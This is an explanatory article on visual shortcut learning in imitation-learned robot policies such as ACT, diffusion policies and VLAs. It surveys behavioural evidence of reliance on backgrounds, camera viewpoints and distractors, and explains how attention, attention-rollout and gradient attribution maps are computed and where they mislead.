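# Detecting visual shortcuts in imitation-learned robot policies with attribution and attention maps

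## What is a visual shortcut in a robot policy, and why can a successful policy hide one?

In imitation learning, a person guides a robot arm through a task, often a few dozen times, while a computer records the camera images and the arm's movements. A neural network then learns to produce similar movements from similar images. This network is called a visuomotor policy, and it maps camera images, and usually the robot's joint positions, to actions. Such a policy can work well for a reason nobody intended. If every demonstration took place on the same wooden table with the same mug at its left edge, the network can rely on the table or the mug instead of the object it has to pick up. Researchers call this shortcut learning, and they often look for it by computing a map of the image regions on which the policy's actions seem to depend.

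### Behaviour cloning and the policies it produces

Most of these policies come from behaviour cloning, which treats imitation as ordinary supervised prediction. The training set D consists of pairs, each an observation o and the action a that the demonstrator took at that moment. Training adjusts the policy π to make this quantity small:

average over all (o, a) in D of ℓ(π(o), a)

Here ℓ measures the mismatch between two actions, and the formula does not include the demonstrator's reasons for acting. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) uses a classification loss for ℓ. For continuous arm movements, engineers usually use the absolute or squared difference.

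A rollout is one execution of the policy, in which each action changes what the robot sees next. The policy's actions have no such effect during training, because the demonstrator chose every action in the data. A small mistake early in a rollout can therefore bring the arm into positions that no demonstration covers, where larger mistakes follow. Spencer and colleagues note that with an error rate of ε per step over T steps, the total error can grow with T²ε rather than Tε.

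Most research on shortcuts studies one of three kinds of policy. The smallest is ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), introduced in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023). It has about 80 million parameters and learns one task from scratch, typically from 50 demonstrations. It predicts an action chunk, the target joint positions for the next k time steps, rather than only the next action. In the paper's simulated tasks, average success rose from 1% at k = 1 to 44% at k = 100.

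A diffusion policy generates an action chunk by starting from random noise and removing the noise in repeated steps, each conditioned on the camera images. A flow policy learns a velocity field that carries the noise to an action chunk, often in fewer steps. Both can represent several good ways of doing a task, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. A network trained on squared error would average the two paths and hit the obstacle.

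A vision-language-action model (VLA) builds on a vision-language model pretrained on images and text, and it receives its task in words, such as "put the spoon on the towel". Well-known examples are Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5. Both generate their actions with a flow, so VLAs overlap with flow-based policies. Researchers still use small policies. *MESA* (2026) compares a diffusion policy with π0.5, and *Bimanual Manipulation Within an 8 GB Budget* (2026) puts a compressed ACT on an entry-level computer.

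The transformers in these policies process an image as a set of regions rather than individual pixels. The image encoder of a VLA typically cuts the image into small squares called patches and turns each patch into one token, a vector of numbers that the network can relate to other tokens. In ACT, a convolutional network first condenses each 480 × 640 image into a 15 × 20 grid of cells, so four cameras yield 1,200 cells. Each cell corresponds to a square of 32 × 32 pixels, but its content also depends on pixels outside that square, so a map drawn over these cells is less spatially precise than it looks.

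### What counts as a shortcut

A visual shortcut is a visual cue that predicts the demonstrated action in training but does not determine the correct action. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, make this precise by dividing whatever shapes an observation into two groups of factors. The factors u, such as the object's position and the instruction, causally influence the right action. The factors v, such as the background, do not. A policy free of shortcuts then satisfies the condition that *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) states as

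P(a | u, v) = P(a | u)

The condition means that, once u is fixed, changing v does not change the distribution of actions. It tends to fail when u and v vary together in the training data and v is easier to learn. In one example from Xing and colleagues, a π0 policy was trained on one instruction from one camera position and a second instruction from another. When given the second instruction from the first camera position, the policy carried out the first instruction.

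Under this definition, a policy can use its surroundings without taking a shortcut. If the table is five centimetres higher, the gripper has to stop five centimetres higher, so a policy that judges this from the table's edge is using a cause of the correct action. A legitimate cue may even be far from anything the robot touches. In one simulated task from *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), the robot must open a drawer when a light bulb is on and move a sliding door when it is off. The bulb sits in a corner of the scene, and a policy that ignored it would fail. "Background reliance" therefore means a shortcut whose cue lies outside the robot and the objects the task needs, rather than any use of the background.

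Xing and colleagues count camera viewpoint among the irrelevant factors, since moving a camera does not move the cup. But it does change where the cup appears in the image, and a policy that turns image positions into arm positions has to account for that. *An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies* (Nakura, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) found that policies cope better with new viewpoints when the part that produces actions takes part in geometric reasoning. A failure after a camera move may therefore come from poor geometric reasoning rather than a shortcut. A wrong grasp doesn't always indicate a shortcut either. In *MESA*'s tests, π0.5 often mistook a peach or a tomato for an apple, which looks like ordinary visual confusion.

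### A cup that always stands beside a bowl

Dai and colleagues give a simple example of a shortcut that the training loss doesn't penalize. A robot learns to pick up a coffee cup from demonstrations in which a bowl always stands next to the cup. It could learn to reach for the cup or for the spot beside the bowl, and either would match the demonstrations.

Some invented numbers show how open the question is. Let c be the cup's position along the counter in centimetres and b the bowl's, with the bowl always 20 cm to the left, so that b = c − 20. The demonstrator always reaches to c. Take a linear policy that computes its reach as

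reach = w₁c + w₂b + k

Substituting b = c − 20 gives (w₁ + w₂)c − 20w₂ + k, which equals c in every demonstration whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1 and k = 20w₂. Every pair of weights that sums to one can therefore fit the data perfectly, and the pairs give different outputs only when someone moves the bowl without moving the cup.

| Weight on cup | Weight on bowl | Error on the demonstrations | Change in reach when the bowl moves 10 cm |
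|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 cm |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 cm |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 cm |

Dai and colleagues prove a general result for linear policies. When input dimensions are perfectly correlated, the true weights fit the training data, but so do the true weights plus any V that gives zero on every training input. The added V doesn't affect the policy's actions until the correlation breaks, and then it corrupts them. More demonstrations with the same correlation do not rule out V, because it gives zero on those inputs too.

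Among the perfect fits, a standard choice in linear regression is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, which gradient descent starting from zero also reaches. If the cup and bowl positions are each measured from their own average, which removes the constant gap between them, this solution gives each object a weight of one half, and the reach misses by 5 cm. There is no such simple rule for deep networks. Xing and colleagues argue that these networks learn simple patterns first and favour factors that vary strongly, so a large bright bowl beside a small grey cup might well get more than half the weight.

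Real demonstrations are never this exact. If the gap between cup and bowl varies by 2 mm, the equal split errs by 1 mm on the demonstrations, and the loss favours the cup. But a person steering a robot arm easily varies by more than a millimetre, so it could take many demonstrations for the error to be distinguishable from that variation.

Dai and colleagues also recreated the situation on a real robot arm, using 20 demonstrations in which the bowl always stood in front of the cup. They report that standard methods could learn to focus on the bowl and then failed once it was gone. Their success rates are weaker evidence for this than the derivation is, because the test scenes also put the cup in new places and rearranged the other objects, so a failure could have several causes.

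The error here is to confuse conditioning with intervening, which the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes. In the demonstrations, whenever the bowl is at 30 cm, the demonstrator reaches to 50 cm. But moving the bowl to 30 cm would not change the demonstrator's reach, which goes wherever the cup is. Behaviour cloning estimates conditional probabilities, while a robot in somebody's kitchen needs interventional ones.

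### Causal confusion

The term "causal confusion" for this failure comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Its opening example compares two networks that learn to drive from images. One sees the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the other sees the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both reach a low training loss, but only the second drives well on the road. The first fails because it brakes only when the brake light is already on, treating an effect of braking as its cause.

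The worse driver had more information. De Haan and colleagues reproduced this effect in two simulated control problems and three Atari games by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the input. In the games, they drew it on the screen as a small number. All policies came close to zero error on held-out demonstrations, but those with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never did. In Pong, the policy with the number on the screen had lower validation loss but earned less reward, so choosing by validation loss would have selected the worse player. According to *BPP* (2026), adding past observations still often hurts robot imitation.

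De Haan and colleagues used interventions to find which inputs a policy should rely on. They trained a single network with randomly chosen inputs switched off, so that it contained a policy for every possible subset of the inputs, and then searched for the right subset in one of two ways. In the first, they asked the expert what to do in states where the candidate policies' actions differed most. In the second, they ran the candidates without consulting an expert and compared the total reward each collected. The second method found the true causes within tens of trial runs on the two control problems, while expert queries proved ineffective on the Atari games. Both methods assume that the observation is a list of separate factors, such as the position of a bowl. For the games, de Haan and colleagues had to train another network to compress each frame into 30 or 50 numbers that served roughly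 as factors. A photograph of a cluttered counter is much harder to separate into factors.

Spencer and colleagues dispute this diagnosis because the previous state and action, which de Haan and colleagues treat as a hidden common cause, are observed in these experiments, so nothing is confounded in the strict sense. With unlimited data covering every state, behaviour cloning would recover the expert's policy. They attribute the failure to covariate shift, meaning that the policy receives inputs distributed differently from those in training, and feedback from its own actions makes the shift worse. They concede that a cause the learner cannot observe would do damage even with unlimited data. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) describes such a case, in which a simulated walking robot cannot sense its heading and is given a compass that the wind disturbs. Imitators that rely on the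 compass walk into walls when the wind changes direction.

Which account is right matters little for visual shortcuts. The brake light responds to the car's own actions, while the bowl stays in place, and if somebody has moved it, the policy can go wrong in the first frame of the rollout, before any feedback. Under either account, the demonstrations lack the images needed to distinguish the cup's role from the bowl's.

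### Why success says so little

A policy that follows the bowl and a policy that follows the cup reach for the same place as long as the two objects stay in the same position relative to each other. Fifty successes in fifty rollouts are then equally likely with either policy, so they aren't evidence of which object a policy follows. Held-out demonstrations from the same scene can't distinguish the two policies either.

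Hsu, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Vision-Based Manipulators Need to Also See from Their Hands*, showed that two policies can succeed equally often under training conditions but differ widely when the scene changes. They cloned two policies from 360 demonstrations of grasping a sponge, one using a camera on the robot's wrist and the other a fixed camera beside the scene. Both succeeded 85% of the time under those conditions. When the researchers changed the table's height, its texture and the distractors (objects the task does not involve), average success fell to 52% with the wrist camera and 20% with the fixed one. These averages do not measure shortcuts alone, because the policy had to adjust its actions to a new table height but ignore a new texture.

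Scenes in which cue and cause agree are also what robot laboratories tend to produce, since they collect data in batches, each with its own room, camera position and set of tasks. Xing and colleagues work out the consequence for two batches that share neither tasks nor viewpoints. They measure how strongly u and v are tied by their normalised mutual information, which is 0 for independent factors and 1 when each fully determines the other. It comes to

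4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the variety, in bits of entropy, of u and of v within each batch. If each batch has one viewpoint and one object position, C is 0 and the tie is complete. Four equally likely object positions per batch make C equal to 4 and the tie 0.5; four viewpoints per batch as well bring it to a third. The value falls only because there is more variety to divide by. However much each batch varies internally, the viewpoint still reveals which batch an image came from, and so which set of tasks to expect. That stops only when the batches overlap. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) draws the same moral for VLAs: more data reduces the problem only when it brings in the relevant variation.

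Researchers can test whether a policy relies on the bowl by moving it and watching what happens, but they have to suspect the bowl first. A kitchen counter has dozens of other candidates, including the tiles, the window light, the edge of the sink and the robot's own shadow. Researchers use attention and attribution maps to shorten that list. Each map is an estimate of which parts of the camera image determine a trained policy's action.

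## Which visual shortcuts have been found in robot policies?

Researchers have found robot policies that depend on the texture of the table, the position of the camera, objects that resemble the target, and scenes that reveal which task comes next. Nearly all the evidence comes from behavioural tests, in which someone changed the cue and the robot failed or did the wrong thing. A few studies use attention maps, usually alongside a behavioural test.

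### Table texture and background

*Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (Xie, Lee et al., 2023) compared how several visual changes affected a policy on a real robot. The policy had learned from more than 115,000 demonstrations, and the robot had to pick up one of six named objects. It succeeded in 91.7% of trials in familiar scenes. With patterned paper on the wall behind the workspace, success was still 88.9%, but the same paper on the tabletop lowered it to 52.8%. New distractors and new lighting lowered it less, to 80.6% and 83.3%. The wall and table figures correspond to 32 and 19 successes in 36 trials each, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

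However, a drop in success does not prove that a policy relies on a shortcut. A pattern around a can, unlike one on a distant wall, may make the can harder to see. The training data may also explain the gap, since it had varied backgrounds but only three tables. In simulation, where Xie and colleagues controlled that variety, the largest drop in success from any single change fell from 40 percentage points to under 10 when they raised the number of training environments from 5 to 100.

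A policy can also depend on background or texture in ways that its success rate doesn't show. The robot in *ForceBand* (2026) picks up an object, squeezes it and puts it down. It still completed all three steps in front of a new background, but changes in background and texture altered how hard it squeezed.

*RefCloth* (2026) uses behavioural tests and attention maps to study tablecloth patterns optimised to disrupt VLAs. It measures attention from the action tokens to the cloth per unit of area, where 1 means the attention is spread evenly over the image. In the main camera's view, two optimised patterns scored 1.27 and 1.47, compared with 0.68 for a plain cloth and about 0.78 for random patterns. The measurements come from eight frozen moments with the same instructions, joint positions and camera geometry, so only the cloth differs. However, the patterns were designed to attack the policy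 and never appeared in its demonstrations, so they are not a shortcut it learned there.

*A³-VLA* (2026) plotted attention from the instruction to the image and found that π0's attention was scattered over the whole picture, while π0.5's stayed on particular patch positions. The π0.5 pattern would fit a policy that has learned where objects usually stand, but without an experiment that moves the objects, the maps are only a reason to suspect this shortcut.

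### Camera viewpoint

In Xie and colleagues' tests, moving the camera reduced success to 45.8%, a larger drop than changing the table caused. Every demonstration had used the same head pose. In *CoRe-VLA* (2026), π0.5 controlled a UR7e arm after training on 100 demonstrations per task. Moving the external camera by 1.6 metres cut success from 98.0% to 13.3%. In 76.7% of all trials, the robot chose an action that did not fit the state of the task, such as grasping a tape measure before opening the lid.

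Neither result can separate a shortcut from poor geometric reasoning. Xing and colleagues get closer, because in their experiments a policy that relies on the viewpoint makes a specific, predictable mistake. They started from Open X-Embodiment (OXE), a collection of more than a million robot episodes from many laboratories, and analysed 27 of its sub-datasets. To measure variety within a sub-dataset, they passed the first image of each episode through pretrained vision networks and compared the resulting vectors x and y in pairs:

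diversity = 1 / average of exp(−t‖x − y‖²)

The exponential is near 1 for two similar images and near 0 for two different ones, so the inverse of its average is large when the images vary. The sub-datasets scored far lower on this measure than ordinary image collections. Even DROID, a robot dataset built for variety, scored several orders of magnitude lower than those collections.

The sub-datasets also barely overlap. Only 165 of OXE's 182,158 distinct tasks occur in more than one sub-dataset, and the images form separate clusters. Xing and colleagues attribute shortcut learning to little diversity within sub-datasets and large differences between them, which together let a policy guess the task from the scene instead of the instruction. Three policies trained on OXE did something like this in simulation. When told to put a spoon on a towel, they consistently picked up a coke can, a task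 that exists only in a different sub-dataset.

The formula 4/(C + 4) for the tie between relevant and irrelevant factors covers only sub-datasets that share nothing. Xing and colleagues also derive an upper limit for those that overlap:

tie ≤ (4 − S) / (C + 4 − S)

S measures the overlap between the sub-datasets by adding up the probability that each one assigns to the objects, instructions or viewpoints that occur in both. It ranges from 0 (nothing shared) to 4 (everything shared). As S approaches 4, the limit approaches zero, provided there is some variety within the sub-datasets.

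Xing and colleagues tested the argument in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks. A robot arm had to put a bowl on a plate, and the bowl's starting position differed between tasks. They built two training sets, each with its own range of camera angles and its own bowl positions, using 200 demonstrations per task. They then showed the bowl positions of each set from the camera angles of the other. A policy that relied on the viewpoint would reach for where the bowl had been in training.

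The test covered a diffusion policy without language input, MiniVLA (a VLA with under a billion parameters), and π0. When the camera ranges were narrow or far apart, all three relied on the shortcut completely and never succeeded on the swapped pairings. π0's pretraining on large robot datasets evidently didn't protect it. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together removed the shortcut, and the policies began to succeed only after it had disappeared. More bowl positions helped the two VLAs but not the diffusion policy, probably because the latter received no instruction to identify the task.

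More variety in the training data can make a policy generalize worse. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but used each one for only one task, MiniVLA's success on new pairings of viewpoint and task dropped to zero, because each viewpoint now identified a single task.

On a real AgileX Piper arm, π0 followed the camera position instead of the instruction after training on demonstrations that paired each of two cameras with a different object. Each swapped pairing was tested in ten trials. People watched the videos and scored each trial 1 if the robot did the wrong task, 0 if it tried the right one and 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous. This shortcut score averaged 0.6, with 20% success. Adding demonstrations of a third object, filmed from both cameras, lowered the score to 0 and raised success to 75%. Generating artificial views from the other camera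 instead gave a score of 0.15 and 55% success.

Adding the third object worked better than expected from the mathematics alone. If each camera filmed as many demonstrations of the third object as of its own object, the association between camera and task only falls from 1 to 0.4. A policy could still fit every demonstration by following the instruction for the third object and relying on the camera for the other two. π0 did not learn to do this, at least in these trials. The added data seem to have made following instructions easier to learn than this shortcut.

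Xing and colleagues also broke the correlation by editing the training images. They cut out objects, filled in the background and pasted in objects from the other sub-dataset. On the real arm, this reduced the shortcut score from 0.8 to about 0.25. But in that experiment one object always came with the left camera and a yellow tablecloth, and the other with the right camera and a bare table, so the result does not show whether the camera view or the table covering mattered. They also acknowledge that they did not identify the specific cues used by policies trained on the larger OXE dataset.

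### Distractors that resemble the target

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, trained ACT in simulation to pick up a red cube with one arm and pass it to the other. Six other cubes were on the table throughout training, always in the same places and colours. Removing them cut completed handovers from 89% to 23%, averaged over three training runs with 50 test episodes each. The arm still touched the red cube in 87% of episodes but lifted it in only 54%, so most of the added failures came in grasping the cube and handing it over, rather than in finding it.

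Chen and colleagues attribute this failure to a spurious correlation between the extra cubes and the task, but cubes that never move or change colour can't correlate with an action that varies. The policy might have used them as fixed landmarks for locating the red cube, though one of the paper's comparisons suggests this isn't the full explanation. When the training scenes always had six cubes but in varying positions and colours, which made them useless as landmarks, the policy still succeeded on the empty table only 34% of the time. Success reached 91% when the number of cubes varied evenly between one and six. Much of the failure may therefore come from the unfamiliar look of an uncluttered table.

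The proposed remedy, Causal-ACT, applies the random masking and reward-based search of de Haan and colleagues to the 153,600 numbers that ACT's image encoder produces per image. With the chosen mask, the policy completed 82% of handovers on the empty table. (The paper's text gives 88%, but its table lists that figure as the rate of touching the cube.) A random mask achieved 48%, so part of the gain comes from training with missing features rather than from finding the right ones. Causal-ACT needs no extra demonstrations, but unlike plain ACT, it needs trial runs with a reward.

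In *What Matters, When?*, Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite change by adding objects that were absent from training. They trained ACT on 100 clean demonstrations for each of two pick-and-place tasks, one with the receptacle in a fixed position and one with its position varied. The added objects and receptacles matched the real ones in colour, in shape or in neither, and the mixed scenes contained one of each kind.

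| Policy and scene | Simulation, fixed receptacle | Simulation, moving receptacle | UR3e arm, fixed receptacle | UR3e arm, moving receptacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ACT, clean | 98.5% | 99.7% | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Standard ACT, mixed distractors | 39.5% | 14.0% | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| ACT with augmented images, mixed distractors | 100.0% | 64.0% | not tested | not tested |
| ACT-Modified, mixed distractors | 94.5% | 88.5% | 13 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

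Each simulated figure for mixed distractors covers 600 rollouts: three training seeds, four evaluation seeds and 50 rollouts for each combination.

Measuring each stage separately, with lifts counted only after a correct pick and placements only after a correct lift, helps locate the failure. With three colour-matched objects in the second task, the robot picked the right object in 39.2% of rollouts. After a correct pick, it lifted the object 93.8% of the time, and after a correct lift, it placed the object 95.5% of the time. With two receptacles that matched the real one in shape, picking stayed at 97.5%, but placement after a successful lift fell to 33.9%.

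These numbers show that the policy failed by choosing the wrong object or receptacle. It could still carry out the movements, since it almost always finished the task after picking the right object. Colour mattered most for choosing the object, and shape mattered most for choosing the receptacle, although either cue would have identified the target in the clean demonstrations. Chavan and colleagues caution that this split may be specific to the objects they used.

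They looked for the same change inside the network by comparing the decoder's internal state, which ACT turns into actions, in clean and cluttered scenes. Standard ACT had clearly different states for picking and placing in clean scenes, but only 13.1% of that separation remained when distractors were present. Training on images with pasted-in distractors preserved 94.8% of it and made the decoder's state almost identical in clean and cluttered scenes, but this version still placed correctly in only 66.3% of cases. ACT-Modified also receives a cropped picture of the current target and trains one attention head to focus on it. Its state changed slightly more under clutter, but it separated left and right receptacle positions better and placed correctly every time. A policy therefore has to keep track of where the target is as well as ignore the clutter.

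Chavan and colleagues treat the internal comparisons as correlational and their attention maps as diagnostic rather than causal, so they added an intervention. In a separate cup-selection test, they replaced the picture of the target cup with a picture of a distractor. The robot then chose the distractor in 35–91% of trials, up from 0–1%. The picture contains no information about where the cup is, so its content must have redirected the choice. This is good evidence about policies that receive such a picture, but it can't show which pixels misled standard ACT, which has no such input.

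A smaller test with π0.5 produced a similar pattern. The robot had to take a medical instrument to one of two places depending on the instrument's condition. In trials that required this choice, the policy succeeded 10 out of 10 times with the visual highlight it had seen in training and 5 out of 10 times without it. Removing the highlight did not affect the other steps. This evidence is preliminary because there were only five trials per subgoal.

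### Scenes that identify the task

If each scene in the training data appears with only one task, a policy can identify the task from the scene and ignore the instruction. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) deleted the instructions for three vision-language-action models in the LIBERO benchmark. OpenVLA-OFT still averaged 69.1% success, down from 97.1%, and π0.5 averaged 51.7%, down from 96.9%. π0 depended more on language and fell from 94.2% to 18.5%. On the group of tasks that all share one scene, none of the three exceeded 10.2% without instructions, so the models must have been using differences between scenes to identify the tasks in the other groups.

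Doing the usual task is a reasonable guess when there is no instruction, so Fang and colleagues also gave the policies different instructions that were feasible in the same scenes. OpenVLA-OFT touched the named object in 4.7% of trials and completed the old training task in 78.6%. For π0.5, the figures were 30.8% and 60.9%. In a set of tasks that named former background objects, removing the old target raised average success from 20.0% to 40.0%. Some of that improvement would occur even with random grasping, because the scene has one fewer wrong object. Fang and colleagues also drew heatmaps of where the gripper closed in 50 trials. These record the robot's behaviour and are not attribution maps.

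*LangForce* (2026) reports that a VLA trained without any instructions succeeded in 44.6% of trials on 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them. This shows that a model can infer the tasks from the scenes, but not that the model trained with instructions ignores them.

Policies can also learn shortcuts from the words in their instructions. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the training data paired the word "red" with a downward movement. GR00T-N1.6, another VLA, then followed 100% of instructions that named a position but only 5% of those that named a colour, because "red" triggered the movement wherever the red object was. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) also describes instructions that trigger familiar trajectories. A policy that reaches for the wrong object may therefore be relying on a language shortcut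 rather than a visual one.

In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, each of two training tasks always comes with its own visual cue, and the test swaps the cues so that they conflict with the instructions. The shortcut rate is the share of swapped trials in which the robot attempts the task that matches the cue. The cue was the camera viewpoint in the LIBERO simulator and a brown or white background in RoboTwin, another simulator. On a real ALOHA robot, a green cup always went to the right and a purple one to the left, and a harder version added a blue towel behind the purple cup.

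| Model | Viewpoint (LIBERO) | Background (RoboTwin) | Cup colour (real robot) | Cup colour and towel (real robot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 27.5% |
| SmolVLA-VLM | 17% | 100% | not tested | not tested |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 45% | 100% | 17.5% | 100% |
| MiniVLA | 100% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| π0 | 99% | 100% | not tested | not tested |
| π0.5 | 100% | 100% | not tested | not tested |

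The LIBERO rates are for the largest difference in viewpoint and come from 240 swapped trials per model. The RoboTwin rates come from 120 swapped trials per model. Both sets of trials span three training seeds. Each real-robot rate comes from 40 swapped trials with a single trained model.

Policies trained on the same demonstrations can differ in how strongly they follow a cue. The paper attributes this to the pretrained vision-language model and to earlier training on robot actions. The effect of earlier action training is clear in RoboTwin, where SmolVLA had a shortcut rate of 0% and SmolVLA-VLM, which differs only in starting with an untrained action network, had a rate of 100%. The LIBERO results are weaker evidence for the effect of the vision-language model. SmolVLA-V1, which uses an older vision-language model, had a shortcut rate of 45%, compared with 17% for SmolVLA-VLM, but both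 rates varied by more than 25 percentage points between seeds. A policy with a low shortcut rate can still fail at the task. In LIBERO, SmolVLA never followed the viewpoint but completed only 10% of the swapped tasks.

To look inside the models, the researchers compared the network's internal representation of the action with its averages for the two training tasks. They call the result the action margin:

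m = (distance to the instructed task − distance to the cue's task) / distance between the two tasks

A positive margin means the representation is closer to the task that goes with the cue. Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint difference, ranking by margin closely matched ranking by shortcut rate (Kendall's τ = 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match). Researchers can compute the margin without rollouts, but they need to know the cue already because the calculation uses swapped images.

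They then blocked the action tokens' attention to one input at a time, layer by layer, and measured how the margin changed. In early layers, attention to the image moved the action towards the cue. In SmolVLA, later attention to the instruction moved it back, but in models prone to shortcuts this correction was weak or reversed. Because the test blocks the whole image, it can't separate the effect of the towel from that of the cup.

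The paper's remedy, task scrubbing, trains a small classifier to predict the task from the visual features while changing those features to make the prediction harder. In LIBERO, it reduced π0's shortcut rate from 99% to 0% and raised success on swapped tasks from 0% to 48%. It was less reliable for π0.5, where one of three training runs kept a shortcut rate of about 90%. Even where scrubbing worked, classifiers trained afterwards could still predict the task from the visual features, although the policy no longer followed the cue.

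## How are attention and gradient maps computed for a robot policy?

Attention and gradient maps require only the trained network and a camera image, without the changed scenes or rollouts used in the behavioural tests described so far. An attention map shows weights that a transformer already computes when it produces an action. A gradient map shows how much a slight change in each part of the image, or of the features computed from it, would change the action.

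### Attention from action tokens to patches

In each layer of a transformer, every token updates itself with information from other tokens. The network computes a query vector q for the receiving token, and a key vector k and a value vector v for each token it can draw on. The weight that token i gives to token j is

a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. Token i then receives the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. The weights sum to 1 over everything token i can draw on. In a VLA, that includes the patches from every camera, the words of the instruction and often other action tokens.

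Each layer has several heads, which compute their own weights in parallel. For one image there is therefore a separate set of weights for every layer l, head h and action position i. The usual map averages them all:

M_j = average over l, h and i of a_ij

A 224 × 224 image cut into 14-pixel patches gives 256 values of M_j. The analyst arranges these in a 16 × 16 grid, enlarges the grid to the size of the image and overlays it in colour. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) computes such maps for π0.5 and OpenVLA at each step of a rollout, averaging over the action positions. An attention weight measures only how strongly two tokens are connected, so a patch with a high weight still contributes little if its value vector is small.

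Queries can also come from tokens other than action tokens. *Gaze Prompts* (2026) uses the words of the instruction, and *Seeing Is Not Reaching* uses the name of the requested object. When a wine bottle was moved to a new place, the share of π0.5's attention from the object name to the bottle rose from 0% to 30%. Such a map shows whether the network connects a word to an object, but not what the action depends on. The attention baseline in *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) is even less directly related to the action. It sums the attention each image patch receives inside the vision encoder, before the model combines the image with the instruction, so the map would be the same for any task in that scene.

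### What averaging can hide

Averaging attention over heads can hide differences between them. *Action QFormer* (2026) plots the heads of a baseline policy separately. Some heads concentrate near the target object, while others shift to irrelevant parts of the image.

The choice of layers matters as well. In π0, *Gaze Prompts* found that attention was nearly uniform in the early layers and, from layer 14 on, collapsed onto a few "sink" tokens, which attract it whatever the image contains. The paper therefore averages only layers 8 to 13 of 18. *World-to-Wrist* (2026) instead uses the last of 36 layers, and *SLIM-0.5B* (2026) uses layer 15 alone. *Look Before Acting* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with late layers. Hiding the tokens of the task-relevant region in early layers greatly increased the action error, but hiding them in the deepest layers hardly affected it, presumably because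 the information had already moved into other tokens.

Averaging over action positions mixes different moments of the planned movement. A chunk of 50 actions may cover both reaching for a cup and lifting it. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) uses only the first two of 50 actions. *SLIM-0.5B* takes the maximum over action tokens, which preserves patches that matter at only one moment but also preserves stray high weights. Averaging over a whole rollout has the same problem. In a task where the robot turns on a stove and then puts a moka pot on it, Shi and colleagues found that attention moved from the stove to the pot.

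A map can highlight an empty tabletop even when the policy does not respond to the table's texture. *Look Where It Matters* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that vision encoders in VLAs use some background patches to store information about the whole scene. These patches have unusually large feature vectors and distort attention maps. When the researchers added four extra tokens to hold this information, the maps became cleaner. Without such tokens, a policy may use the information stored at a background patch without depending on what the camera saw there.

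### Attention rollout

In deeper layers, a patch's token no longer represents only its own patch, because earlier layers have mixed in information from others. Attention rollout, introduced by Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tries to trace this mixing back to the input. A transformer layer adds what a token receives to what the token already contains. To represent this, the method averages each layer's attention matrix W with the identity matrix I and multiplies the results:

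Â_l = 0.5 W_l + 0.5 I

R = Â_L · Â_(L−1) · … · Â_1

Each entry of R is the total weight of all paths from an input token to a final token, where a path's weight is the product of the weights of its steps.

In a two-layer example, an action token attends only to itself in the first layer and only to patch P in the second. P's token puts 80% of its first-layer attention on patch Q and 20% on itself. Averaging with the identity matrix I makes P's token 60% P and 40% Q after the first layer. In the second layer, the action token keeps half of itself and takes half from P's token, so it ends up with 30% from P and 20% from Q. The second layer's raw map would show only P, although 40% of the image information came from Q.

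Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small language model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They compared the attention scores to the effect of replacing each word with a blank. At the last of six layers, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. For a larger pretrained model, they compared the scores to gradients instead, and the correlation was poor for both raw attention (0.09) and rollout (0.13).

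Cui and colleagues apply attention rollout to a flow policy based on π0. They average the attention matrices over heads and several denoising steps, multiply the results across layers, and average the rows for the actions the robot is about to execute. When the policy samples inconsistent actions, it crops the region highlighted by the map and processes it again at higher resolution.

Rollout leaves out the value vectors and the layers between attention steps, so *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats it as an approximation of how attention spreads information. Rollout also works less well in models where each token can draw only on earlier ones, as in OpenVLA. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout favours the first tokens in such models, while *AtMan* (2023) found large artefacts at the last two image patches.

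*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that, in image classifiers, rollout ignores which output it is meant to explain. Raw attention has the same limitation, which is serious for robots. In π0 and π0.5, one action token holds all the joint commands for a time step, so neither kind of map can separate the inputs used for the gripper command from those used for the elbow command.

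### Gradients with respect to the input

A gradient map starts from a single number s computed from the action, such as the gripper's sideways movement. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also trains the network, computes how s responds to each input value x_p:

g_p = |∂s / ∂x_p|

For a colour image, the analyst usually takes the sum or the maximum over the three colour values of each pixel.

In the linear cup-and-bowl policy, reach = w₁c + w₂b + k, the gradients with respect to the two positions are w₁ and w₂. If the policy relied equally on both objects, these gradients would show it. But a camera policy receives pixels instead of positions, and a pixel gradient describes how the output changes when a pixel gets slightly brighter, not when the bowl moves.

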